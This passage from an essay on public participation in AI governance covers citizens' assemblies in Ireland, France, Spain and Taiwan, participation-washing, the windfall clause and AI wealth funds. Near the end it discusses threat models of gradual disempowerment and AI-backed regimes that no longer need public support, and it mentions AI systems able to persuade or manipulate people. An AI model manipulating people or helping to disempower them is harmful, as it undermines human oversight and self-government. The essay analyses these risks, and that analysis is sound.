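Organisers can also publish several statements instead of one. In a method that Anthis and colleagues call generative social choice, a model writes a set of statements that represents views in proportion to how many participants hold them. With ten statements, any tenth of the participants who share a view should find one that expresses it. Smaller groups would still need protection, and reading a random sample of the interviews would help. If the model's summary left out a view held by 2 percent of participants, people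 reading 200 randomly chosen interviews would have about a 98 percent chance of finding someone who held it.

### Who owns the microphone

In the first stage of Landemore's proposal, OpenAI, Google and Meta would ask the public about themselves. A company could shape the answers without falsifying any, by asking what people want from AI before asking whether they want it at all, or by having its chatbot mention cures more often than layoffs. Its model would then summarise the answers. Landemore sees the danger and suggests having several models debate the draft, so that there is a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but a few companies would still control all the models.

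The problem is more acute when AI agents represent people. Anthis and colleagues suggest using agents where a decision depends on information that a company or government can't share with the public. A woman's agent might then agree to a policy whose reasons she isn't allowed to see. She couldn't tell whether it had represented her well, and if Google had built the agent and also held the information, she would have to trust Google about both.

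Opponents of the Harvard laboratory raised the same kind of complaint in 1976. The NIH paid for recombinant DNA research and wrote its safety rules, which the biochemist Jonathan King compared to having the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety. The city of Cambridge, which had no research grants at stake, dealt with this by choosing the board and writing its question itself. Landemore wants the United Nations to guarantee that a process the companies start doesn't end up belonging to them, but she would bring the UN in to convene the concluding global assembly, after the companies had written the questions and the first draft. A public body could write the questions and keep the original answers from the start, while the companies only connected it to their users.

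## Whether participation changes what is decided

A public body could write fair questions, keep every answer and then do nothing with them. Supporters of participation often point out that members of an assembly learn a lot, or that the public trusts decisions made this way. But learning, trust and a change in the decision can each happen without the others.

The Belgian panel on AI led its participants to trust AI more. It could not have changed the text of the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. Most Belgians probably never heard of the panel, so it can hardly have made them more willing to accept the Act.

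Influence on a decision is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations, 12 of which the government already planned to carry out. If the government carries out those 12 and rejects the other eight, it can say it adopted 60 percent of the proposals, although the assembly changed nothing. The assembly would have had more influence if the government had adopted only two recommendations, neither of which it had planned.

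### Ireland's vote on abortion

Since 1983 the Irish constitution had given an unborn child a right to life equal to its mother's, which made nearly all abortions illegal. In July 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, to consider the abortion law and four other subjects. Parliament's resolution required the assembly's report on abortion to go to a committee of both houses. It also required the government to respond to each recommendation and to say when it would hold any referendum needed for those it accepted.

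In April 2017, 87 percent of the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly who voted wanted to change the constitution's article on abortion, and 64 percent thought abortion should be available for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. Many politicians had expected much more cautious recommendations. A parliamentary committee then recommended repealing the article and allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters approved the repeal, and a law with the 12-week limit followed in December.

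The assembly probably did little to change voters' minds, since about three-quarters of them said in the broadcaster RTÉ's exit poll that they had always known how they would vote. It had more effect on what politicians were willing to offer. Micheál Martin, then leader of the opposition, had been against repeal but came out in favour of it in January 2018, after the committee's hearings. Ireland might well have repealed the article eventually without an assembly, though perhaps with a narrower law.

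Other Irish assemblies have achieved less. One on gender equality recommended replacing a passage about women's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. In March 2024 the government held a referendum on a weaker wording, in which the state would "strive" to support care within families. Almost 74 percent of voters rejected it. Some disability campaigners opposed it as too weak, while other voters had different reasons.

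### France's 149 proposals

After the "yellow vest" protests over fuel taxes, President Emmanuel Macron asked France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, a group of 150 people chosen by lot, how to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations.

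The members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. President Macron accepted 146, rejecting a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre compared the proposals with what the government was doing. It found that 15 had survived unchanged, 55 had been weakened or altered, and the government had rejected 79. The Convention's success rate was therefore 98 percent if Macron's promises count, 47 percent if only proposals that survived in some form count, and 10 percent if only unchanged proposals count.

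France's Citizens' Convention for Climate wanted to end domestic flights by 2025 wherever a low-carbon journey took less than four hours. The 2021 climate law banned them only where a train took less than two and a half hours, which affected just a few routes. Ministers and Convention members could fairly disagree about whether the government had adopted the proposal, since it kept the idea but dropped most of the substance.

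The promised referendum never happened either. The Convention wanted the constitution to say that France guarantees environmental protection, but the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, and the government gave up in July 2021. Members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it treated their proposals. Reporterre is a campaigning outlet and counted before the law passed, so its figure of 10 percent may be too low. Still, the members' mark is hard to reconcile with Macron's 98 percent.

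### What Spanish local governments did

Famous cases like these are a poor guide to what usually happens. Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, used documents and 162 interviews to trace 571 proposals from 39 participatory processes that municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. By 2014, local governments had fully implemented 35 percent of the proposals, altered or partly implemented a little under a third, and dropped a similar share.

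That is better than cynics would expect, and probably a little flattering, because the worst-run processes left no records to study and many of the people interviewed were local officials. The more useful finding is which proposals survived. Font and colleagues estimated the chance of full implementation for different kinds of proposal and process:

| | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
| Governing politicians and civil servants both fully backed it | 46% |
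| At least one of them did not | 17% |
| It fitted existing policy | 42% |
| It challenged existing policy | 26% |
| It came from participatory budgeting | 51% |
| It came from another kind of process | 30% |

Cheap proposals also did better than expensive ones. The town's size, wealth and previous experience of participation made no significant difference. Font and colleagues conclude that many successful proposals would probably have gone ahead even if nobody had asked the public, as with the government that already planned 12 of the 20.

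Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's budget, had the best record of getting proposals implemented. Font and colleagues attribute this to councils setting the money aside beforehand and residents often overseeing the work afterwards. Processes with facilitators, outside experts and good information also had more of their proposals implemented. Better facilitation may have persuaded officials, or councils that spent money on a process may already have been more willing to listen.

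An AI company that consults the public has the same incentives as these councils. A proposal to make its chatbot more polite costs little and fits what the company already wants, but delaying its next model would be expensive and challenge its whole strategy. Spanish councils were most likely to drop proposals of the second kind.

### Taiwan's rules for Uber

Taiwan has tried public participation in making technology law. In 2014 civic-minded programmers and a government minister started vTaiwan, a process for developing rules on digital issues. In 2015 vTaiwan took up Uber, whose unlicensed drivers had angered the taxi industry. People voted on one another's statements on Polis, the tool that Anthropic later used, until it was clear which statements most groups supported. These included requiring passenger insurance and driver registration.

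The organisers then took the points of agreement into a live-streamed meeting, where officials, Uber and taxi associations had to respond to them. In 2016 the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that passengers could hail through an app, with registered and insured drivers. Uber resisted, left the country for two months in 2017 over heavy fines, and returned to work with licensed rental companies. Further rules in 2019 pushed its drivers towards the taxi system.

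By vTaiwan's own count, about 80 percent of the 26 issues it had handled by 2018 led to some government action. Counting any action is a generous measure, and ministries chose which issues to bring and could ignore the results. Officials used vTaiwan less after 2018. Join, a separate government platform, has a more dependable rule. If 5,000 people sign a petition, the responsible ministry must reply within two months, though it doesn't have to agree.

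### What the successes have in common

In the cases that changed a decision, somebody with power had made a commitment before anyone knew the result.

| | Commitment made beforehand | Who had to answer | Who took the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion | A resolution of parliament | A parliamentary committee, then the government | Voters, then parliament |
| France, climate | The president's word | The president | Mostly parliament |
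| Taiwan, Uber | Points of agreement would set the meeting's agenda | Officials, in public | The transport ministry |
| Spain, participatory budgeting | A sum of money | The council | The council |

France's promise was the most ambitious and the least protected. Macron alone made it, so he alone could reinterpret it, and he could not commit the Senate. Ireland's parliament promised only a hearing, a reply and possibly a date, but it put this in writing, and another body could hold the government to it.

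These features may not have caused the successes, though. Governments are most willing to commit when they already want to act, and Irish politicians had good reason to want political cover for a change that many of them thought inevitable. Consistent with this, Font and colleagues found that support inside the administration predicted a proposal's fate better than anything else. A written commitment is still useful to outsiders, because a government's refusal to make one is a sign of its intentions before anybody gives up four weekends to take part.

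### Ireland's missing assembly on AI

Ireland would be an obvious place to repeat the method with AI. In December 2025, a parliamentary committee on AI made 85 recommendations in its first interim report, including a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The committee repeated the call in its second report on 9 June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, said that AI would affect every sector of the economy and that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Geoghegan belongs to Fine Gael, one of the parties in government.

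The government does not appear to have acted on the committee's call for an assembly. A week after the second report, Micheál Martin, by then Taoiseach (prime minister), answered questions on AI strategy in the Dáil, the lower house, and proposed a forum of government, trade unions and employers to study AI's effects on work. Neither he nor any of the nine deputies who questioned him mentioned an assembly, according to the transcript in Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026). One of the nine, Malcolm Byrne, chairs the committee, but he used his turn to discuss a proposed social media ban for under-16s.

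In October, Martin was still describing plans for the forum at an international AI summit in Dublin, according to LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026). The forum could be valuable because unions can bargain in a way that assembly members can't. But it would give no seat to students who haven't found a first job, and the teenagers whose worries Geoghegan cited have no union.

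The government did follow another of the committee's recommendations by setting up a national AI office. Font and colleagues would predict this, since the government had already committed to the proposal. The office's seven board members include a former senior civil servant as chair, two academics and two company executives, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The committee had also wanted the office to consult standing panels of young people, older people and people with disabilities, according to Mondaq's *Oireachtas Joint Committee On Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*.

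Starting an assembly takes a resolution of both houses, as the Taoiseach explained (Dáil Éireann, 2025), and an official promise doesn't guarantee that an assembly will be held. The previous government promised four. By May 2024 three had finished, but nobody had set up the fourth, on education (Dáil Éireann, 2024).

Even if the AI assembly met, some questions would be outside Ireland's control. Ireland's AI bill is a technical measure that adds nothing to companies' obligations under the EU's Act, according to Mondaq's *Irish Government Publishes The Regulation Of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). Irish citizens could still say a lot about schools, hospitals and retraining, which the Irish government controls, but they would have to take their views on frontier models to Brussels.

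### Has deliberation produced a law on AI?

The closest example comes from Taiwan. In March 2024, when fraudsters were using fake videos of famous people in online advertisements, the digital ministry under Audrey Tang texted 200,000 random phone numbers. It then chose 447 people to match the population, who discussed the problem online in small groups. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that makes large platforms verify who is paying for advertisements and disclose which ones use deepfakes.

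These rules closely resemble what the participants wanted, and they are binding. But Tang, who ran the exercise, is the main source for the claim that it produced the law. The government was already working on measures against fraud, and almost nobody defends fraud, so it might have passed something similar anyway. The law also deals with advertisements and does not regulate the companies that build the models.

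The American ballots on data centres changed binding local rules more directly, but voters weren't required to hear the evidence together first. Several deliberative exercises on AI have mainly produced requests for more deliberation. The Belgian panel asked for another panel, and in 2026, 99 people from government, business, universities and the wider public met for a day in Edinburgh and recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI for the whole United Kingdom, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. These requests are reasonable, but governments can agree with them for years without changing anything about AI.

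### Do the losers accept a fair process?

Participation might still be worth having if it helped people live with decisions they disliked. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept a result as fair. Democracies depend on it, and any decision on how fast to build AI will leave many people disappointed.

In April 2026 Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, reported an experiment on it with 181 American crowdworkers, recruited to balance liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic workers over foreign ones. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

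- 42 people first talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions, and later explored a map of other participants, where they could read about people's experiences and hear recordings of their voices.
- 48 people had the interview but did not see the map.
- 44 people saw the map but had no interview.
- 47 people only voted and learned the result.

Everyone then saw a decision that went against their own vote. Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the map trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations. A typical person who saw it was more trusting than about three-quarters of those who didn't. They also said they understood the decision better and were more willing to abide by it, though the effect on willingness was smaller (0.34) and statistically less certain. The map had no meaningful effect on their support for the policies, so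 they seem to have accepted losing without changing their views.

The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but on its own it didn't significantly increase their trust in the result. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the map, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed (0.71 minus an interaction of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so resented losing more strongly. If that is right, a company that uses AI to interview its users may make them feel heard without making them more willing to accept its decisions.

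The experiment is limited because its participants were paid volunteers and no real minimum wage depended on the result. To make sure everyone lost, Fulay and colleagues also chose which profiles each person saw, so that a supporter of the $30 wage saw mostly opponents. This was a legitimate way to study losing, but it creates a more disturbing problem, because people came to trust a result the researchers had fixed in advance. One participant who had not seen the map correctly suspected that the process was "rigged".

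In a set of studies published in 2019, however, the Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that people's acceptance of a decision depended much more on whether they got the outcome they wanted than on how it was made. One of Fulay and colleagues' participants said that when the vote went his or her way, "they must have listened".

In a survey experiment with 3,102 Belgians, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested how an assembly affects political support among people who don't take part. Compared with an ordinary decision by politicians, an assembly raised support when the government adopted all its recommendations and lowered it when the government adopted none. Governments may therefore lose support by consulting an assembly and then ignoring it, which gives them a reason to keep promises to act on recommendations, but also a reason to ask only questions whose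 answers they can accept.

### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means consulting people to win approval for something the organiser intends to do anyway. In a 2020 paper that discussed it, *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned that the word "participation" covers very different arrangements, including unpaid work. For example, people who pick out traffic lights in photographs to solve a CAPTCHA may be helping to train an AI system, but they have no say in what it does. Sloane and colleagues wanted organisers to recognise such contributions as work, and to build long-term relationships with the people they consult instead of holding one-off events.

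Fulay and colleagues' result shows why participation-washing could be effective, since a well-designed display of other people's stories can raise trust even when it has no bearing on the decision. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech in which Claudia Chwalisz asked whether exercises run by AI labs are real oversight or "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". Her organisation has an interest in this criticism because it promotes independent assemblies that compete with the labs' version, but the labs have kept control of both the questions and the decisions.

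Outsiders can't see an organiser's motives, but they can check for some signs:

- **Dates.** The organiser had signed the contract or trained the model before it asked anyone.
- **Missing options.** Participants can choose between versions of a plan but can't reject or postpone it.
- **No terms.** Nobody published, before the start, who would answer the recommendations, by when, and on what grounds they could refuse.
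- **The wrong numbers.** The final report gives the number of participants and how satisfied they were, but not what became of each proposal.
- **No return.** The organiser never goes back to the participants to show them the result and ask whether it reflects what they said.

None of these signs proves bad faith. Participants may agree with the organiser, in which case an honest process changes nothing, and a small charity may lack the staff to track every proposal. OpenAI's 2025 exercise passes part of the test, because the company said which kinds of proposal it had turned down, but it fails on the last sign. The strongest sign is probably that an organiser has consulted people several times and can't name one decision that the consultations changed.

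Defenders of advisory processes reply that these can lead to binding ones, and Ireland's experience offers some support. In 2011 a group of political scientists ran an unofficial citizens' assembly with money from a private foundation, to show politicians that it could work. The next year the government set up an official convention, which led to the 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage. An assembly that considered abortion followed. The parliament of German-speaking Belgium went further in 2019 and created a permanent citizens' council that chooses subjects for assemblies. Politicians who reject an assembly's recommendations have to explain why.

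In both places an elected parliament took the next step, under pressure from voters that a private company doesn't face in the same way. Chwalisz herself calls the labs' exercises "important building blocks". But after several of them, neither Meta nor Anthropic has promised to be bound by the next one. Ireland took seven years to go from its unofficial experiment to the vote on abortion, and Amodei expects very powerful AI in far less time than that.

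## Whether a share of the gains can replace a say

Suppose in 2045 a former translator in Nairobi has a comfortable income for life, and her doctor can cure the diseases that killed her parents. Wealth from AI pays for all of this, but nobody asked her what she thought about building AI. People who value a say only as protection against neglect could reasonably tell her she has lost nothing.

### How people could do well without a voice

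*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes how political participation could become unnecessary. People usually defend participation on three grounds: it brings in information, it makes decisions reflect many interests, and it is good in itself. A superintelligent system might already have the information, and it might work out what people want by observing them, without votes or surveys. Participation might still be good in itself, or people might come to think it "quaint and perverse" if it only made decisions worse. Bostrom and colleagues raise this possibility without recommending it.

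Abundance would also make generosity cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 percent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, which would take about six doublings. Rulers that rich would need to be only slightly generous. They call this minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

Most people already accept some arrangements in which they benefit without having a say. Airline passengers don't vote on how mechanics maintain the engines, and they care more about a safe flight than about making that decision. But they can choose not to fly, and the inspectors who ground unsafe aircraft work for an elected government.

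### What a good policy would have to achieve

Bostrom and colleagues ask what people of almost any political outlook should care about more than usual if superintelligence is coming. They group their criteria under four headings:

- Efficiency: the world gets the benefits soon, and avoids catastrophe and needless chaos.
- Allocation: everyone exposed to the danger gets some of the benefit, cheap good causes get funding, and wealth and power don't become more concentrated than necessary.
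- Population: nobody mistreats digital minds that can suffer, and societies limit the creation of new ones. (If digital minds could vote, one that made a million copies of itself could swing an election.)
- Process: the people in charge are wise, understand the technology, and can act quickly and change old rules.

Bostrom and colleagues treat ordinary people's interests mainly as a question of allocation. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk, so they think fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits. They also want people to keep control of their own lives, and point out that most would rather be certain of that than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten people's lives.

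However, none of the process criteria requires anyone to ask the girl what she wants. This is partly because Bostrom and colleagues list only what superintelligence makes more important, and they say the list may be incomplete. They treat consent and participation as principles that societies may have to abandon, reinterpret or protect more carefully. For example, if an AI system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, a person's agreement might count only if she had her own AI adviser.

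### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies share the benefits by promising to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would then be legally binding. Making it in advance would cost little, because few companies expect to earn that much.

In their illustrative version, the rate depends on the company's profit as a share of world output:

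| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the part of the profit in its bracket, as with income tax. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06 percent of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues work through the case of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when one forecast puts world output at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would give nothing from the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion and 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion, or about $488 billion in total. Split equally among 10 billion people, that is $49 each for the year. Small changes in the assumptions make a big difference:

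| Case | Total given | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| One company earns $5 trillion | $488 billion | $49 |
| One company earns $10 trillion | $1,488 billion | $149 |
| One company earns $2.5 trillion | $22 billion | $2 |
| Two companies earn $2.5 trillion each | $45 billion | $4 |
| One company earns $5 trillion, but world output is twice as large | $45 billion | $4 |

A company pays the 20 percent rate only on profits above 1 percent of world output, so halving the profit cuts the payment by 95 percent. Two equal rivals never reach that threshold. A more competitive industry would therefore pay people almost nothing, though governments could still tax it. If the money went only to the poorest tenth, each person would get $488, about five months' income for someone living on $3 a day.

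O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to be politically legitimate, but they leave the details open. They also tell companies that signing could generate goodwill and make governments less likely to tax them heavily or seize them. They add that people who keep their standard of living thanks to the payments may be less likely to start a "destabilizing response". Preventing a riot would be good, but the payments might also weaken the protests and strikes by which people without influence have often won a say.

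### Shares for everyone

In 2025 Bostrom proposed another approach, which he calls open global investment. Private companies would develop advanced AI under rules set by their home government, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Outsiders would have a bigger stake than in a secret national project, and shareholders usually get votes.

Those votes go to people with money, though. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Broadcom, which supplies the company with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion worth, or roughly 12 million shares at that price. A data worker in Nairobi who saved up for one share would have had no noticeable influence.

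A public wealth fund would give people a stake without requiring them to buy it. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026, to be run nationally and funded partly by AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026). Citizens could receive the returns directly. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas exploratory and invites people to choose among them "through the democratic process". The fund would be for American citizens, so it would not benefit people in other countries.

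OpenAI has also reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). If a company worth $1 trillion did this, the stake would be worth about $147 for each of 340 million Americans. At a return of 4 percent, it would pay each of them about $6 a year. The company would have to become many times more valuable before the payment could replace anyone's wages.

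In October Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5 percent of its shares, if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline, as Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The fund could pay "specific populations" directly, but Anthropic would own it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not said who would oversee the fund or receive the money.

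Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want insurance against regulation. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, refers in general terms to critics who worry that the government would regulate companies it partly owned. A safety rule that cut a company's profits would also cut the government's income, and perhaps every household's dividend, so voters might oppose rules they would otherwise support.

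The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill in Congress, would combine a share of the gains with a say in the companies. It would require the companies it covers to give half their equity to a fund that pays the public directly, and it would give the federal government voting rights and board seats, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Companies could challenge the law as unconstitutional, and even if it survived, only Americans could vote for the government that held those seats.

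### A benefit that someone can withdraw

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gives one reason why a share might not be enough. Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her life whenever he likes, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because she depends on his staying kind and has to keep him happy. Similarly, a woman who lives on a dividend from an AI company might think its next model is dangerous but say nothing, for fear of losing her income.

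By this standard the windfall clause does better than Anthropic's fund, because a signatory can't simply change its mind, while Anthropic's board can decide whether to add shares. A defender of benefits without votes could argue that courts can protect a legal right to an income, but governments can change laws, and people without a vote have no peaceful way to remove a government that does.

A vote doesn't make a benefit secure either, but it can make the benefit politically damaging to cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut. Walker became unpopular and abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. The winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised larger dividends, though the legislature didn't pay everything he had promised.

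### Why rulers need pressure

The Indian economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. His explanation is that newspapers and opposition politicians tell the government that people are starving, and that a government that has to face voters has a motive to help them.

China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials, afraid to report failure, exaggerated their harvests, so the government thought it had about 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. It kept the policies that had caused the disaster in place for three years, and no opposition party could campaign against them. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, although millions died in Bengal in 1943 under British rule.

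Critics dispute borderline cases, such as the 2002 hunger in Malawi. Sen himself says that democracy has been much worse at ending India's everyday malnutrition, which kills more people over time but rarely makes the news. This limits how far his argument applies to AI. A democracy would probably respond quickly to mass layoffs in one month, but it might not respond quickly to wages that fell slowly for 20 years.

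Bostrom and colleagues' hypothetical system would solve Sen's problem of information, because it could identify hungry people without newspaper reports. It wouldn't by itself solve the problem of motive, because whoever controlled the system would still have to want to feed people. Knowing exactly what people want also makes it easier to manipulate them. If the system had no human controller, the outcome would depend on whether its developers had given it the right goals.

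### Why the rich shared the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained in 2000 why a promised share may not be believable without a say. They asked why the rich in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer men, who were likely to tax them. Their answer was the threat of revolution:

1. Poor people can threaten a revolt only occasionally, for instance during a slump.
2. The rich can promise to share their wealth, but once the danger has passed they have no reason to keep paying.
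3. The poor know this, so the promise may not stop a revolt.
4. Giving them the vote does, because they can then set taxes themselves after the crisis is over.

Suppose workers can threaten a revolt one year in ten, and the rich pay only when threatened. A promise of $1,000 a year is then worth about $100 a year. Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that the rich can avoid sharing power if the threat is constant, since they will have to keep paying anyway. They think this helps explain why imperial Germany, with its strong labour movement, built a welfare state but kept power from parliament.

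The theory fits Britain's Reform Act of 1832 well, because the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted to prevent a revolution. It is less convincing for women's suffrage, which many countries introduced without any danger of revolt.

If AI did most of the work and guarded the buildings, strikes and revolts might stop being a threat. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes this argument about whole societies. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If AI could do those jobs and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would lose much of their reason to listen to citizens. This could happen without anyone planning a takeover, as each company and government chose the cheaper or more effective option.

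Bostrom and colleagues had already warned that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without support from the public or even from other elites. That is a problem for their hope of epsilon-magnanimity. A very rich regime could afford to be generous, but if it no longer needed anyone's support, only its own goodwill would stop it from cutting payments to zero.

### Pensioners and oil states

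Pensioners are the best evidence against the claim that people lose influence when nobody needs their work. In the 2020 American election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Since 2011 Britain has generally raised the state pension each year by the growth in earnings, the growth in prices or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. The main parties have repeatedly promised to keep this policy even though it is expensive.

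Retired people can keep their political influence for decades, as long as officials count the votes and obey the result. But those officials, and the soldiers who would have to enforce a cancelled election, are people, and many of them have parents who draw a pension. Pensioners also own a lot of property, and younger voters expect to be old one day. We can't infer from this whether votes would still protect people if hardly anybody worked and machines did the policing.

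The record of some oil-rich states seems to support the opposite view, that rulers can look after people without giving them a say. Qatar and Saudi Arabia have provided their citizens with free health care and many government jobs for decades, although neither has a national legislature with real power over the ruler. They have done this even though oil revenue makes them much less dependent on taxing people's work, and so more able to ignore their citizens.

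But the Saudi government was most generous when it was afraid, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits, and the interior ministry banned protests. Rulers may also decide who gets a share. In Qatar, where roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, migrant workers receive far less than citizens.

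Kuwait shows how quickly people can lose their share of the gains. Its elected parliament often challenged ministers until the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. The government then revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, who had no parliament to complain to. Many of them lost state benefits, at least for a time. In Equatorial Guinea, where the same president has ruled since 1979, oil has brought in billions of dollars since the 1990s, but much of the population is still poor.

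Norway shares its oil wealth and lets people vote on how to use it. But Norwegian men and women could both vote by 1913, more than half a century before companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. The country therefore had strong democratic institutions before it had oil wealth, whereas the Gulf monarchies became rich first. Norway's government also still depends on its citizens' work, so its example can't show whether a democracy would survive AI that made that work unnecessary. It does suggest that people are more likely to keep a share of the wealth if they win a say before the money arrives.
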